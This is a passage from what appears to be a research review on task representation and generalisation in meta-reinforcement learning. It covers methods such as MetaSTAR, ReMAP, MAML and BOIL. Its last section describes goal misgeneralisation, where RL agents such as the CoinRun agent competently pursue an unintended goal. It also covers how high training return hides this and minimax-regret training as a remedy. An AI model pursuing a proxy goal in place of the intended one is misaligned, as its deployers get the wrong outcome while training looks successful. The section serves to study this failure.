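MetaSTAR was the best method inside the training range in all four cases. Outside it, MetaSTAR was clearly better than the alternatives only on the ant task, and even there it did poorly. An excluded direction is on average 22.5 degrees from the nearest trained one. An ant that ran in the nearest trained direction would keep about 90% of its speed towards the goal, but MetaSTAR's return fell by 78%.

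The cheetah result does not show successful extrapolation either. The excluded speeds are on average 0.25 metres per second from the nearest trained speed, which adds an error of about 50 over 200 steps. A cheetah that ran at the nearest trained speed with its usual accuracy would therefore score about −103, slightly better than MetaSTAR's −107. MetaSTAR's encoder seems less dependent on which policy collected the data, but these results give little reason to think its task representation works for objectives outside training.

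Another remedy is to leave actions out of the encoder's input. Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran (2025), in *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, infer the task from states and rewards alone. They also prevent policy training from changing the encoder, as VariBAD does, so that the task representation does not become tied to the policy's current behavior. Their method adapted faster than earlier ones on Meta-World's ML-10. But even without actions, the states can still reveal the policy, because an ant that runs north visits different states from one that runs east.

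### Moving task inference to a new body

If a task representation really describes the objective, it should not depend on the robot's body. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a task-inference module on a very simple simulated agent, then reused it unchanged on four complex ones: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a cheetah and an ant. In the four types of task, the agent had to reach a position or hold a speed, either forwards or backwards.

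The ReMAP system works in three stages. An inference module reads the last 48 steps of positions, speeds and rewards, and identifies the type of task. A high-level policy then sets a short-term target, such as a speed of 2 metres per second. Finally, a separate controller for each body turns that target into joint movements.

On all four bodies, a classifier could nearly always identify the type of task from the vectors, which is good evidence that the representation distinguishes tasks. In a separate test with forward goals, the vectors varied linearly with the distance to the goal, along almost the same line for every body. This is more informative than a cluster plot because it shows that the vectors preserve the order and spacing of the goals.

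The evidence that the policy uses the representation is good for the type of task but weaker for the exact target. The predicted type decides whether the controller receives a position or a speed, so a wrong prediction would produce the wrong behaviour. However, the formula for the short-term target takes the true target value as an input:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \alpha_t (m^* - m_{t-1})$$

Here $m_t$ is the short-term target and $m^*$ is the true target. The high-level policy chooses only $\alpha_t$, the fraction of the remaining distance to cover. If the true target is 10 metres, the last short-term target was 4 metres and $\alpha_t$ is 0.5, the next one is 7 metres. Because the agent is given the true target, it does not have to discover it from its rewards. On the cheetah, ReMAP's final squared error in reaching positions was 0.005, against 2.79 for the best earlier method, but knowing the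 target may explain much of this difference.

The study shows that the ability to recognise familiar objectives transfers to unfamiliar bodies, but it does not test new objectives. The simple agent and the complex ones faced the same four types of task with targets from the same ranges, and the inference module learned with the correct task labels. This transfer is still useful because ReMAP needed about 38 million steps of experience for all four bodies, while the best earlier method needed 160 million.

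### Feature reuse or rapid learning?

Methods such as MAML adapt by changing the network's weights, so there may be no separate task vector to transplant. The comparable question is which weights have to change. Adaptation may work by rapid learning, where a few gradient steps substantially change the features the network computes from its input. It may instead work by feature reuse, where meta-training has already produced suitable features and adaptation only combines them differently.

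In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu and colleagues (2019) tested whether MAML succeeds by quickly learning new features for each task or by reusing features it already has. They let only the last layer adapt to each new task, and most of MAML's benefit remained, both in classifying images from a few examples and in simple RL tasks. Feature reuse therefore explained most of MAML's success on those benchmarks, where the test tasks closely resembled the training tasks.

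In *BOIL* (2021), Oh, Yoo and colleagues let every layer except the last adapt to a new task. Their method classified images more accurately than MAML, with especially large gains when the test images came from a different kind of dataset. Changing the features seems to matter more when the new task is less like the training tasks, since the old features are then less suitable. This evidence comes from images, so it supports the same conclusion about RL only indirectly.

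Feature reuse limits what an agent can learn when only its linear last layer adapts. That layer outputs $w^\top \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ are the features of state $s$ and $w$ are the weights that adapt. If $\phi$ is the same for an open drawer and a closed one, every choice of $w$ gives the same output for both, so the agent cannot learn to close the drawer only when it is open unless its features change too.

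### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A representation can pass all these tests and still encode the wrong objective. The best-known example comes from Langosco and colleagues (2022), who trained an agent on the platform game CoinRun. The agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided enemies and jumped over gaps, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had kept its navigation skills but used them to pursue a different goal.

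Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarises their definition as having two conditions. The agent's behaviour must look more like the pursuit of some goal than like behaviour without one, and the agent must earn little of the intended reward. The definition doesn't specify how little. The first condition distinguishes an agent that heads steadily for the wrong place from one that moves aimlessly because the level is unfamiliar.

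A high return in training cannot rule this out. Suppose the coin is worth 1 and is away from the end in a fraction $p$ of training levels. Ignoring discounting, a perfect coin-seeker has an average return of 1. An agent that always runs to the end without touching the coin on the way has an average return of $1 - p$, so the difference is

$$J_{\text{coin}} - J_{\text{end}} = p$$

In the original training levels, $p$ is zero. The two agents can take the same actions and earn the same rewards, so more training on those levels doesn't favor either one. If one level in a thousand has the coin elsewhere, their average rewards differ by only 0.001, and training may well stop before that difference has an effect.

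*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves more generally that an agent with the wrong goal can be close to optimal by average return if situations that separate the two goals are rare enough in training. The paper proposes training the agent to minimise its regret (missed return) in the situation where that regret is largest. In the example, the agent that runs to the end has a worst-case regret of 1 even if the coin moves in only one level in a thousand, while the coin-seeker's is 0. The paper proves that agents close to optimal by this measure are robust to goal misgeneralisation. Training must still include, or be able to generate, some levels that separate the goals.

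In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied which goal an agent learns when several fit its rewards equally well. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of one colour and shape in a maze, then trained some of them on a second object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

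The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent. In 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, compared with 50% for guessing. Shape usually mattered more than colour, so an agent trained on a red cross would tend to prefer a blue cross to a red ring. But agents in a similar maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues preferred colour, so this is not a general rule.

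After learning to reach a second object, agents also still valued features of the first, even when the second object did not share them. If both objects were red, the second stage strengthened the preference for red, and agents learned less about the new shape. This makes sense because an agent that already heads for red things can earn the reward without responding to shape. Training on the same two objectives in the reverse order could change the agent's final preferences.
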